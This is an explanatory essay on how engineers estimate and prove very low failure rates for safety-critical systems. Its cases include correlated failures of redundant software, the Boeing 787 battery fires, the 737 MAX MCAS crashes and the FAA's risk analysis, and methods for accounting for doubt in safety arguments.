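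Let θ be the chance that a newly written version fails on a particular input. It is high for hard inputs and low for easy ones. Averaged over all inputs:

P(one version fails) = mean of θ

P(two versions both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

If versions failed independently, the probability of a joint failure would be the squared mean. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, each version fails on a tenth of those, and no version fails on the rest. Each version then fails on 1 input in 1,000, so independence predicts a joint failure on 1 in a million. The true figure is 1 percent × 1/10 × 1/10, or 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher.

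Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that use different methods. They replaced the variance with a covariance, which measures the extent to which the same inputs are hard for both methods. The covariance can be zero, or negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the two versions fail together less often than independent versions would. This is a reason to have teams use different methods as well as keeping them apart. However, engineers cannot use the model alone to determine the covariance for two real programs.

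### Why tests cannot confirm independence

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program that vote on the output, each of which fails once in a million runs. The system fails if at least two versions fail on the same run. If the versions fail independently, this happens in about 3 runs in a trillion, or about once in 100 million hours at one run per second. Without assuming independence, the probability of system failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100. So even if we know exactly how reliable each version is, we know very little about how reliable the system is.

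An engineer might test whether the versions fail independently by running them together and counting shared failures. In another example, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so independence implies about 3 system failures in 10 billion hours. If the true rate is 1 in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would still have about a 92 percent chance of showing no shared failures. Seeing none, the engineer would conclude that the versions were independent and underestimate the failure rate by a factor of about 300.

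Knight and Leveson could reject the assumption that versions fail independently because their programs failed often enough to provide data on joint failures. Programs reliable enough for an airliner would provide no such data in any practical experiment. For a voting system to fail less than once in a billion hours, every pair of versions must also fail together less than once in a billion hours. Measuring a pair's joint failure rate at that level is as hard as testing the complete system to the same level, which Butler and Finelli show to be impractical.

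Engineers also cannot easily estimate the dependence between failures from past projects. Littlewood and Strigini point out that having kept shared failures low on earlier systems gives only modest confidence about the next one.

### Redundancy as a basis for regulation

Downer argues that engineers use redundancy both to make a system reliable and to prove that it is, and the second use concerns him more. Laboratory tests might show that a part fails once in 10,000 uses. If a regulator lets engineers multiply the failure rates of two such parts, they can claim that both will fail together only once in 100 million uses, without any further testing. He doubts such claims because the backups may not fail independently, and for several other reasons.

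A redundant system needs a mechanism to detect a failure and switch to the backup, or to compare the outputs and choose between them. If this mechanism had its own backup, the pair would need another mechanism to manage it, and so on. At some point the design relies on a single element that has to work. Designers can give this task to the pilot, but then the calculated reliability of the aircraft does not include it, because regulators assess crews separately.

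Extra parts can also damage the rest of the system when they fail. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a 1 in 10 chance of failing on a flight, and a tenth of failures are explosions that destroy the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of losing the aircraft is about 2.8 percent. With four, the chance that all of them fail is close to zero, but an explosion is more likely, so the chance of losing the aircraft rises to about 3.9 percent. The probabilities are deliberately absurd, but Boeing made the same kind of argument for giving the 777 two engines.

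His last objection is that "separate" and "different" have no exact meaning. When Boeing sought approval for the 747-400, American and European regulators had identically worded rules on keeping redundant wiring apart. The Europeans read theirs more strictly, and Boeing had to redesign the wiring late in the process.

Downer accepts that redundancy makes aircraft safer, but he claims that demanding numerical proof almost forces designers to add redundancy even where it increases the risk. Boeing's reasoning about the 777 suggests that manufacturers can resist that pressure. Downer's criticism of the calculations is stronger. The FAA partly answers it by refusing to rely on a calculation alone or to assume that backup systems fail independently. But manufacturers show independence largely through engineering judgment, which Downer considers the weakest step.

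### What separation and dissimilar designs can achieve

Engineers can guard against many common causes of failure. Butler and Finelli consider it reasonable to assume that physical faults in electronic units are independent if the units have separate housings and power supplies, electrical isolation and enough shielding. They object to extending this assumption to design errors, which these measures do not prevent.

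Airlines can guard against a repeated maintenance error like the one on flight 855 by assigning different people to different engines. Downer notes that they must do this to be allowed to fly twin-engined aircraft on long ocean routes. Designers can also use instruments that work on different principles, for example by measuring altitude with air pressure, radar and satellite signals.

Dissimilar programs are most useful where the system has a safe way to stop. The Airbus A310 has two different programs for its slats and flaps, the movable surfaces that help the wing produce lift at low speed. If their outputs differ by too much, the system disconnects without having to determine which program is right, and the crew can still land using backup procedures. The design becomes dangerous only if both programs are wrong in nearly the same way, because comparing them then doesn't reveal the error.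 A system that must keep working throughout the flight cannot disconnect when its programs disagree.

Engineers can use common mode analysis to find a power supply that feeds both channels or a pipe that runs too close to an engine. They can then remove the weakness, which is more useful than estimating its probability. But the analysis covers only causes that somebody thinks of, and before 1982 nobody had considered that volcanic ash could stop all four of an aircraft's engines.

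An analysis that finds no remaining shared cause does not prove that β is zero, but engineers who then multiply the failure rates treat it as zero. In the two-channel example, the design meets the limit only if at most one failure in 20,000 is shared. At 10 failures per million hours, a channel would take 2 billion flight hours to fail 20,000 times. Based on Boeing's count of flight hours in 2025, the world's fleet of larger commercial jets would take about 25 years to fly that long, and a design that just met the limit would be expected to have only one shared failure in that time.

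## When have certified failure estimates been badly wrong?

Two Boeing airliners went into service with safety assessments that proved badly wrong. On the 787, Boeing predicted that a battery cell would vent (burst open and release hot gas or liquid) about once in 10 million flight hours, but it happened twice in the first 52,000. On the 737 MAX, Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly correct a fault in a new flight-control system, but the fault led to two crashes that killed 346 people. Both errors came from assumptions about batteries and pilots that nobody had properly tested, not from the arithmetic.

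### The Boeing 787 batteries

On 7 January 2013, cleaners found smoke in the cabin of a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston. A mechanic opened the equipment bay and saw flames at the front of a lithium-ion battery. The aircraft had flown only 169 hours. Nine days later, a battery of the same model failed on an All Nippon Airways 787 as it climbed. The pilots diverted to Takamatsu, where the 137 people on board evacuated on emergency slides. Regulators then grounded the fleet.

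Boeing had classed venting with smoke as hazardous, which set a limit of one in 10 million flight hours, and venting with fire as catastrophic, with a limit of one in a billion. According to the NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), Boeing estimated that venting would occur at about the rate the limit allowed. The expected number in 52,000 hours is then 0.0052, and the Poisson formula gives the chance of two or more:

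1 − exp(−0.0052) × (1 + 0.0052) ≈ 1 in 74,000

A third cell vented a year later, on an aircraft with a modified battery. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Emergency Evacuation Using Slides* (2014) reports that the fleet had accumulated just under 250,000 hours by then.

| Period | Cells that vented first | Flight hours | Hours per event | Rate compared with the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
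| To January 2013 | 2 | 52,000 | 26,000 | 385 times |
| To January 2014 | 3 | 250,000 | 83,000 | 120 times |

Both counts stop just after an event, which makes the observed rates look somewhat high, and two events are too few to estimate a rate precisely. But even the lowest rate compatible with two events in 52,000 hours, at the 95 percent confidence level, is about 47 times the prediction.

Quartz's *The one-in-a-billion risk of battery fire that happened twice in 52,000* overstates the number of fires, because the Takamatsu battery did not catch fire. The one-in-a-billion figure came from a design requirement, not from battery records. Boeing had concluded that overcharging was the only known way for a cell to vent with fire, so it required protections that would let a battery overcharge less than once in a billion hours. The NTSB found no sign of overcharging in Boston. The protections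 may have been as reliable as Boeing claimed, but the fire started in another way.

### How a record of no failures became a failure rate

The battery's Japanese maker, GS Yuasa, had no service record for the 787's cells. It used the record of about 14,000 industrial cells of similar construction, none of which had reported a failure. A record without failures does not mean a failure rate of zero, so GS Yuasa calculated the highest rate compatible with the record at a 60 percent confidence level. This is the rate λ at which the chance of seeing no failures in the total operating time T would be 40 percent:

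exp(−λT) = 0.4, so λ = 0.92/T

The company then adjusted the result for the size of the cells. The Japan Transport Safety Board objected that the company should have used a confidence level of 90 or 95 percent. At 95 percent, the right-hand side becomes 0.05 and the estimate rises to 3/T, which is 3.3 times as high. This change would have corrected only a small part of an error of more than a hundredfold.

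The larger problem was using industrial cells as evidence about aircraft cells. The NTSB accepted the method as normal practice for parts that work under similar stress, but found no documented comparison of how the two kinds of cell would be used. Aircraft cells, for example, go through repeated changes of altitude that industrial cells do not. Their chemistry also differed somewhat. GS Yuasa argued that this could change the effect of a failure but not its probability.

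### The short circuit that was supposed to stay in one cell

Each battery has eight cells. In November 2006, GS Yuasa drove a steel nail through one cell of a fully charged development battery to cause an internal short circuit. The cell released smoke, and its neighbours grew hotter but did not vent. Boeing concluded from this test and the industrial record that a short circuit would ruin only the cell in which it occurred. The safety analysis therefore did not consider that one overheating cell could make the next overheat. In Boston, the overheating spread from one cell to the other seven.

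The test battery was an early design and lacked the ground wire that connects the installed battery's metal case to the aircraft. GS Yuasa also did not heat it to its maximum operating temperature of 158°F. When Japanese investigators later ran three nail tests, the overheating spread in both tests with the ground wire connected but not in the one without it. The investigators think the first cell swelled, melted the insulation around it and touched a metal bar, which let a large current flow through the case. The ground wire can't be the whole explanation, because the NTSB's test at 158°F without one destroyed every cell.

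The FAA had warned in 2006 that lithium-ion batteries were much more prone than older types to internal failures that cause runaway heating. Its special conditions for the 787 required a design that ruled out such heating, yet it accepted Boeing's proposal to leave the internal short-circuit test out of the certification programme. Boeing's safety assessment neither stated nor justified its assumption that the heat would stay in one cell, and reviewers at Boeing and the FAA missed the omission.

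### MCAS and the assumed pilot

On the 737 MAX, the mistaken assumption was about the crew. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) is software that moves the horizontal tail to lower the aircraft's nose when a sensor indicates that the nose is too high relative to the oncoming air. The MAX has two of these sensors, but the original MCAS used only one at a time. On 29 October 2018, a badly calibrated sensor on Lion Air flight 610 was off by 21 degrees, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed into the sea off Indonesia. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 after another false reading.

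The NTSB reported in 2019 that Boeing had classed unintended activation of MCAS on the 737 MAX in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic. That classification allowed the system to rely on a single sensor. If Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic, the FAA's ban on catastrophic single failures would have ruled out the design.

The choice of hazard class depended on how fast pilots would react. In its guidance, the FAA expects them to recognize and respond to an uncontrolled movement of the tail within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic", according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the MAX. Boeing acknowledged in its hazard assessments that a reaction slower than ten seconds could be catastrophic. The company mentioned the test in at least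 six internal documents, but the committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA about it.

One slow reaction is too little evidence to estimate how often airline crews would react slowly. But the crews who met the real fault had a harder task than the pilots in Boeing's simulator tests. The NTSB found that those tests moved the tail without simulating the false sensor reading, so the test pilots did not also face the stall warning and the conflicting speed and altitude alerts that such a reading causes. Boeing also had not told airline pilots that MCAS existed.

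During development, Boeing also raised the largest single movement MCAS could command from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but it did not redo its analysis of single and multiple failures. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing told the FAA that its engineers had identified false data from one sensor as a possible failure but had left it out of that analysis as a matter of engineering judgment. They had also considered repeated activations no worse than one. Boeing concluded that none of this broke the rules, and an FAA review in early 2019 agreed. If they were right, a manufacturer could follow the approved process and still leave out of its analysis the failure that destroyed two aircraft.

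### The risk analysis between the two crashes

On 7 November 2018, the FAA issued a directive with instructions for handling the fault, according to FlightGlobal. In December, it estimated the remaining risk using the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), which predicts how many accidents a known fault will cause over the rest of a fleet's life. Engineers estimate how often the fault will occur, how likely it is to end in an accident and how many people would die, and combine these figures with the amount of flying they expect.

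The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* reports that the FAA's analysis predicted 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths if Boeing did not fix MCAS. That crash figure is 770 times the 0.02 threshold above which the FAA must issue at least a directive. The FAA issued its directive before this result, although the newspaper presents the directive as a response to it. According to the House Transportation Committee, the prediction already assumed that the directive was in force. The prediction covered a fleet of 4,800 aircraft over about 30 years.

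The FAA let the MAX keep flying because it expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019. The published totals give a rough estimate of the risk in the meantime, though this is not the FAA's own calculation. If 4,800 aircraft each fly for 30 years, 15.4 crashes amount to one per 9,400 aircraft-years. An average of about 400 aircraft in service over the seven months before the fix would fly about 230 aircraft-years, so the chance of another crash in that time would be about 1 in 40.

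This result assumes that only one crew in 100 would fail to respond properly. AINonline's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) describes this as a conclusion that 99 out of 100 crews could follow the directive and react within 10 seconds. If one activation in 100 ends in a crash, 15.4 crashes imply about 1,540 false activations over the life of the fleet, including two or three before July 2019. Changing only the crews' failure rate gives the results below.

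| Share of crews that fail | Crashes over the life of the fleet | Chance of a crash before July 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3,600 | 0.4 | 0.07% |
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 15.4 | 2.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 22% |
| 1 in 2 | 770 | 71% |

The Ethiopian crash came three months after the analysis. ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* reports that an FAA spokesman later defended such analyses, saying they tend to overstate risk because they take the most conservative approach. The 1 in 100 figure was not conservative, given that a Boeing test pilot had already failed to react in time, though the FAA may not have known about that test.

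Steve Dickson, the head of the FAA, told Congress in December 2019 that the agency had not known the root cause of the first crash when it made its decision. He later wrote that the agency had known that a faulty sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down. The full investigation took another year, but the FAA already knew enough to examine what would happen if crews did worse than it assumed.

### Pilot error in certification

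The FAA considers it infeasible to assign probabilities to crew errors in certification, yet its analysis of the MAX included such a probability. Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian how he chose a similar figure for a different problem. He asked several FAA pilots how likely a crew was to respond wrongly, and their answers varied hugely. He then used his own experience to settle on an average of 1 in 100. A different figure could have changed the result substantially.

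His account supports the FAA's reluctance to use these numbers in certification. A crew's performance depends on training, workload, how clear the warnings are and what else is going wrong, so a figure from one emergency may not apply to another. A probability can also look precise even though someone guessed it.

But an analyst who leaves the number out and assumes that the crew will respond correctly is still guessing, because the calculation then treats the chance of a wrong response as zero. For MCAS, even using the FAA's later figure of 1 in 100 for that chance would have revealed a serious problem. At 3,000 flight hours per aircraft a year, 15.4 crashes over the life of the fleet is about 36 per billion hours, or 36 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition.

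An analyst can calculate how reliable crews would have to be for the design to meet the limit, instead of estimating how often they make errors. For the MAX, no more than one crew in 3,600 could fail to handle the emergency. Boeing could not have shown this for an emergency its customers' pilots had never heard of, and that would have been a reason to change the design. The calculation needs an estimate of how often the sensor gives false readings, but manufacturers already estimate failure rates for such parts.

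### What changed between 2020 and 2024

The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had made MCAS less dependent on the pilots. The revised software compares the readings from both sensors and does not activate if they differ. It can act only once for each high reading, and pilots can overcome it by pulling back on the controls. Pilots also train for the fault in a simulator. Boeing had worked hard to avoid simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots could not switch freely between the MAX and the previous 737.

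In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, and how that system can fail. The requirement covers the information that Boeing had withheld, but it still relies on manufacturers to recognize which test results matter.

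The Act also ordered an independent review of TARAM. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) could not assess the MAX analysis, because FAA managers gave the committee a copy but refused to discuss it. The committee made 13 recommendations about the method in general. It wanted the FAA to:

- show how uncertainty in the inputs affects the result;
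- measure how flight, maintenance and cabin crews perform in a wide range of situations;
- model failures in more detail, as the American nuclear regulator does;
- have independent experts check the analysis after significant incidents.

The committee also found that the FAA had only one recognized expert in the method and no formal training course. Jones said he had heard that the agency was already setting up a group to improve its analyses.

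The FAA's 2024 rule on latent failures did not introduce probabilities for crew error, so manufacturers may still assume that the crew responds correctly to a clear and manageable warning. Whether a warning is clear and manageable is still partly a judgment, and that judgment was wrong in the assessment of MCAS.

### Which errors could engineers have found beforehand?

*737-Cabriolet* (Downer, 2011) uses Aloha Airlines flight 243 to argue that some assumptions look mistaken only after an accident. On 28 April 1988, about 18 feet of cabin roof tore off the older Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet over Hawaii. The escaping air swept a flight attendant out of the aircraft to her death. The pilots landed the plane, and the other 94 people on board survived.

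Boeing's engineers had expected a crack in the aircraft's skin to stop at the next reinforcing strap, so that a small flap would open and release the cabin pressure safely. They had tested this by driving blades into a pressurized section of fuselage. But this aircraft had made almost 90,000 flights, and many small cracks along a row of rivets joined into one long tear.

Downer calls this an "epistemic accident", an accident caused by a false belief that engineers had good reason to hold at the time. No test reproduces service conditions exactly, so engineers have to decide which differences matter, and some of those decisions will be wrong. He concludes that even careful engineers in well-run organizations cannot prevent every such accident.

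The NTSB's account of Aloha 243 weakens that defence. The NTSB blamed the airline for failing to detect extensive damage and criticized the FAA for not requiring inspections of all the joints that Boeing had proposed checking. Boeing also knew that the bonding in early 737 joints could deteriorate and lead to cracks. Trusting the straps may have been reasonable when Boeing designed the aircraft, but by 1988 there was good reason to inspect older aircraft more closely.

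Boeing's 787 assumption is harder to defend as reasonable at the time. The draft FAA guidance that Boeing was using called for manufacturers to justify critical assumptions, and to be more cautious where they could not. Downer's argument does apply to the ground wire, whose importance may have been obvious only in hindsight. But GS Yuasa could probably have found the problem without knowing that the wire mattered, by running a few tests on the final battery, installed as on the aircraft and heated to its temperature limit.

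A development battery had already caught fire during charging in November 2006, and a cell had overheated and vented in a test of the electrical system in July 2009. Investigators suspected internal short circuits in both cases. Ladkin (2014), in *NTSB report on Boeing 787 APU battery fire at Boston Logan*, argues that these failures contradicted the safety assessment and that nobody at Boeing or the FAA seems to have noticed.

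The 2006 fire supports him better, because a short circuit in one cell had apparently led to another being overcharged. The 2009 failure stayed in one cell, as Boeing had assumed such failures would. Both batteries had also been through unusual charging conditions, and GS Yuasa redesigned the battery after the second failure. Even so, two failures during development should have cast doubt on a venting rate calculated from a record of no failures.

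Boeing had more direct evidence about MCAS, including the test pilot's result from six years before the first crash. Comparing the hazard assessment with the final software would have shown that the assessment described a weaker system. Boeing could also have tested a false sensor reading in a simulator, using equipment it already had. These checks required no new knowledge of how aircraft or pilots behave.

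The frequency of short circuits in the 787's cells was much harder to predict. Japanese investigators considered metal particles, damaged separators and lithium deposits from charging in the cold, but could not identify the cause even after extensive tests. Boeing's modifications therefore included better insulation between cells and a sealed steel enclosure with a duct to the outside, to limit the damage if a cell still failed. When a cell vented on a 787 at Tokyo's Narita airport in January 2014, the other seven kept producing normal voltage and the enclosure kept the escaping liquid out of the cabin.

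## How much should doubt about a calculation raise its answer?

Doubt should raise the answer by roughly the chance that the calculation is unsound, multiplied by the probability of disaster if it is. When the calculated figure is as low as one in a billion, this addition can be far larger than the figure. The 787 battery was an example. It failed more often than calculated, and a false assumption explains this much better than bad luck does.

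Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out the argument for catastrophes that could kill a billion people or more. An expert who calculates a probability gives the chance of disaster on the condition that the reasoning is sound. The people at risk need the chance of disaster without that condition. If X is the disaster, A means that the argument is sound, and the vertical bar means "if", then:

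P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an engineer calculates that a system will fail catastrophically once in a billion flight hours. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation is unsound, and in that case the system fails once in 100,000 hours.

1. The sound case contributes 0.999 × 1 in a billion, or about 1 in a billion.
2. The unsound case contributes 0.001 × 1 in 100,000, or 10 in a billion.
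3. The overall figure is about 11 in a billion per flight hour.

About 91 percent of the total comes from the possibility that the calculation is unsound. Using better parts to cut the calculated rate to one in 10 billion would lower the total only from 11 to 10.1 per billion, while halving the chance of an unsound calculation would lower it to 6. The correction matters much less for more common risks. If the calculated probability were 1 in 100, a 1 in 1,000 chance of error could raise it by about a tenth at most.

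### How often are calculations unsound?

Ord and colleagues divide the possible errors into three kinds. The theory can be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The model can leave something out. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had neglected reactions involving one form of lithium. Finally, the calculation can contain a mistake. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. By this division, the 787 and MCAS assessments had faulty models.

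Nobody has reliable statistics on errors in risk assessments, so the paper relies on indirect evidence. One analysis of biomedical research estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the time. These comparisons are loose, because more people check a certification analysis than a drug chart, but the analysis also has many more steps that can go wrong.

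The paper's main example of a long argument concerns the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator. Physicists had used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk that the collider would create a form of matter able to consume the Earth at less than 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 percent, more than a million times the estimated risk.

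Two researchers noticed a flaw in the collider's safety case after the machine had run for five years. The Earth's survival had been counted as evidence of safety, although nobody would be here to observe the opposite. But their corrected upper limit on the probability of disaster was under one in a trillion per year, lower than the original. An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, so the probability of disaster if the argument is unsound needs its own estimate.

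### The conservative bound

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, avoid that estimate by assuming the worst. They start from the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. Its software-based protection system was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough. The regulators accepted 1 in 1,000, partly because a simpler hardware system could support a stronger reliability claim. Part of the reasoning seemed to be that fair confidence in 1 in 10,000 made it safe to treat a failure rate no worse than 1 in 1,000 as certain.

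To test that reasoning, suppose an assessor has confidence 1 − x that the probability of failure is at most y, and will say nothing more. The most pessimistic belief that fits this statement is that the system fails with probability y if the claim is right and fails every time if it is wrong. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most:

y × (1 − x) + 1 × x = x + y − xy

The assessor can put this number into a larger calculation without understating the risk. The bound is never lower than the doubt x, however strong the claim y is. The Sizewell reasoning would require 99.91 percent confidence in the 1 in 10,000 claim.

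Meeting aviation's limit of one in a billion requires far more confidence. If each flight hour counts as one demand, 99 percent confidence in a rate of one in a billion only bounds the probability of failure at just over 1 in 100. To bring the bound down to one in a billion, the assessor would have to claim a rate of one in 10 billion with 99.99999991 percent confidence. If that confidence were justified, the assessor would be wrong about fewer than one in a billion such claims, and the industry will never make enough of them to check this.

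### Backup claims

A more practical way to lower the bound is to show that the system would still be fairly safe if the main claim failed. Strigini (2025) gave an invented example in a June workshop talk, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*. Suppose 90 percent of new airliner models have an accident at most once in 10 million flights, but the other 10 percent have one every 100 flights. A passenger who boards a new model without knowing which kind it is faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000.

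Now suppose the engineers can show, from separate facts, that the risk would be no more than 1 in 10,000 even if their main claim were wrong. The passenger's risk becomes:

90% × 1 in 10 million + 10% × 1 in 10,000 ≈ 1 in 100,000

This modest backup claim lowers the bound a hundredfold, whereas strengthening the main claim from one in 10 million to one in a billion would have made almost no difference. Regulators already like to see support for backup claims, and Strigini thinks they are right, although it would be unnecessary if the main claim were certain. The steel enclosure around the modified 787 battery supports this kind of claim, because it limits the harm even if cells vent more often than Boeing predicts.

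Engineers can also use several backup arguments, in case the first one is wrong. Ord and colleagues praise a 2008 study that did this when assessing whether the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, could make a dangerous black hole. The study first argued that any black hole would decay almost at once. If that was wrong, a lasting black hole would probably keep its electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made similar black holes that did visible harm. If that was wrong too, the black hole would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or be of a kind that would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers still see.

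A backup claim adds little support if the mistake that defeats the main claim defeats it too, just as a backup pump adds little safety if the same fire disables both pumps. It can also be hard to foresee how the parts of an argument interact. *Limits to dependability assurance* (Littlewood, 2007) describes a model of an argument that relied on software tests. With some starting beliefs, more than 17,000 tests without a failure lowered confidence in the software from 99.6 to 66.8 percent, because such a clean record also made it more likely that the tests could not detect failures. Adding a second supporting argument sometimes lowered confidence too. With other plausible starting beliefs it helped, and Littlewood was unsure how often such drops in confidence would occur in practice.

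### Is the correction just a guess?

Both numbers in the second term are hard to justify, and the answer is sensitive to them. The table varies these two guesses and keeps the calculated rate at one in a billion.

| Chance that the calculation is unsound | Rate if unsound: 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion | 2 in a billion | 100 in a billion |
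| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 in a billion | 11 in a billion | 1,000 in a billion |
| 1 in 100 | 2 in a billion | 100 in a billion | 10,000 in a billion |

This is a fair objection to quoting "11 in a billion" as a finding, but it doesn't justify going back to one in a billion, which amounts to guessing that the second term is zero. Engineers can also work out how reliable the system would need to be if the calculation were unsound. If the chance of an unsound calculation is 1 in 1,000, the second term stays within one in a billion only if the system would fail no more than once in a million hours even if the calculation were unsound. Engineers can try to support that backup claim with evidence.

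*How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) calls for companies and regulators to study how often safety claims have been wrong, and by how much, which could replace some of the guesswork. Littlewood cites an estimate from in-service experience of about one failure per 10 million hours for each software system on an aircraft. The correction would be small (left-hand column) if systems with unsound calculations failed at about that rate, but they probably fail more often, because the figure is an average over systems that mostly work.

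Another objection is that doubt could just as well lower the answer. Ord and colleagues reply that a probability close to zero has almost no room to fall. A forum essay, *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, adds an exception. Doubt moves an estimate back towards what one would have believed without the argument. In a lottery with a billion players, one would already have put a given player's chance of winning at one in a billion, so no correction is necessary. This exception doesn't cover a new and complicated machine, which has no such starting estimate.

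The same doubt applies to this argument, as the people who proposed it admit. In their example, they raise a reported probability of one in a billion to one in a million. If there is only a 10 percent chance that they are right to do so, the best estimate is still about one in 10 million, a hundred times the reported figure.

### The worst case and what service rules out

Bishop and colleagues concede that their bound is too conservative to be useful when it rests on prior belief alone, because it assumes that an airliner with a flawed safety assessment will crash in its first hour. The bound also applies only to the next demand. Someone who is 99 percent confident that the accident rate is no more than one in a billion per hour gets a bound of about 1 in 100 for the first hour. Applying that figure to each of 1,000 hours would put the chance of no accident at about 1 in 23,000, but the same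 beliefs imply a chance of at least 99 percent. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives examples of the opposite error, in which an assumption that is pessimistic for one measure of safety produces an optimistic answer for another.

Accident-free service quickly makes the worst case less severe. A system that fails every hour cannot get through 1,000 hours, so after that much service without an accident, the worst remaining possibility is a system that fails about once in 1,000 hours. That rate is high enough to matter, but such a system could still have run this long without failing. The table applies the 2011 method to a claimed failure rate of one in a billion, held with 99 percent confidence. The last column adds a backup claim, treated as certain, that the system fails at most once in 100,000 hours.

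| Accident-free flight hours | Bound per billion hours, no backup claim | Bound per billion hours, with backup claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 million | 101 |
| 1,000 | 3,700 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 38 | 38 |
| 1 million | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 10 million | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The backup claim has nearly all its effect on the bound before the aircraft has much of a record, and none afterwards. The bounds in the later rows depend heavily on the initial 99 percent confidence and on future hours resembling past ones. They also never fall below one in a billion unless the assessor states a further belief at the start. The assessor could state a level of confidence in some still lower failure rate, which the bound would then approach instead, but experts are poor at judging such extreme probabilities. Bishop and colleagues think experts would be more comfortable giving some probability to the system having no design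 faults at all, at least if it is very simple.

Service experience therefore answers much of the objection, but people have to fly before that experience exists. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, propose letting a fleet grow only as fast as its safety record justifies, so that few people are exposed while the doubt is greatest. There is no equivalent for a disaster that would destroy the Earth, because nobody could correct the design after the first failure.

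### When a single number misleads

The figure of 11 in a billion is an average of two possibilities. The rate of catastrophic failure is almost certainly one in a billion per hour, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is 1 in 100,000. A fleet that flies 90 million hours therefore has about a 9 percent chance of at least one catastrophic failure. Using only the average rate would give 0.99 expected failures and suggest a 63 percent chance of at least one. At the higher rate, the fleet would suffer about 900 failures if nobody grounded it. An insurer pricing the first flight can use the average, but a regulator deciding how closely to watch the fleet needs to consider both possibilities.

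A range is also more informative when the same evidence supports several claims. Littlewood notes that 4,602 demands without a failure justify 99 percent confidence in a failure probability below 1 in 1,000, 90 percent confidence in 1 in 2,000, or 50 percent confidence in about 1 in 6,700. Readers can't judge how strong the evidence is for any of these figures without its confidence level. A regulator once told Littlewood that he believed the Airbus A320's flight control system was "a 10⁻⁹ system", but gave no confidence level.

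Sometimes even a range is more precise than the evidence supports. Doubts add up across a long argument, as *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) shows for structured safety arguments about advanced AI models. If an argument rests on ten claims and their doubts are added together, each claim needs 99.5 percent confidence to leave 95 percent overall. At 98 percent each, the overall figure falls to 80 percent, and few experts can tell 98 percent confidence from 99.5. Experts can more easily identify the weakest claim, which helps engineers decide where to look for more evidence.

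The black-hole study gave no probability and concluded only that there was no significant risk. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), its co-author Michelangelo Mangano gave a figure of less than 1 in 10⁴⁰ in a talk. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the physics is so much larger that the exponent is almost meaningless. The three layers of argument are more informative, because a critic can see what would have to be wrong for the collider to be dangerous.

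## How much trouble-free operation would prove a very low failure rate?

It takes about 3 billion failure-free hours to show, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to fly that long. Boeing counted 78.3 million flight hours for the world's larger jets in 2025, and at that rate they would need 38 years.

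### The rule of three

The calculation is the one GS Yuasa used for the 787's battery cells, but at 95 percent confidence instead of 60. After T hours without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate λ comes from:

exp(−λT) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3/T

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The rule also works for systems that act only on demand, such as the one that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. To show a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 with 99 percent confidence, engineers need 46,000 demands without a failure. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reports that engineers ran such a test on the protection software of the Sizewell B power station.

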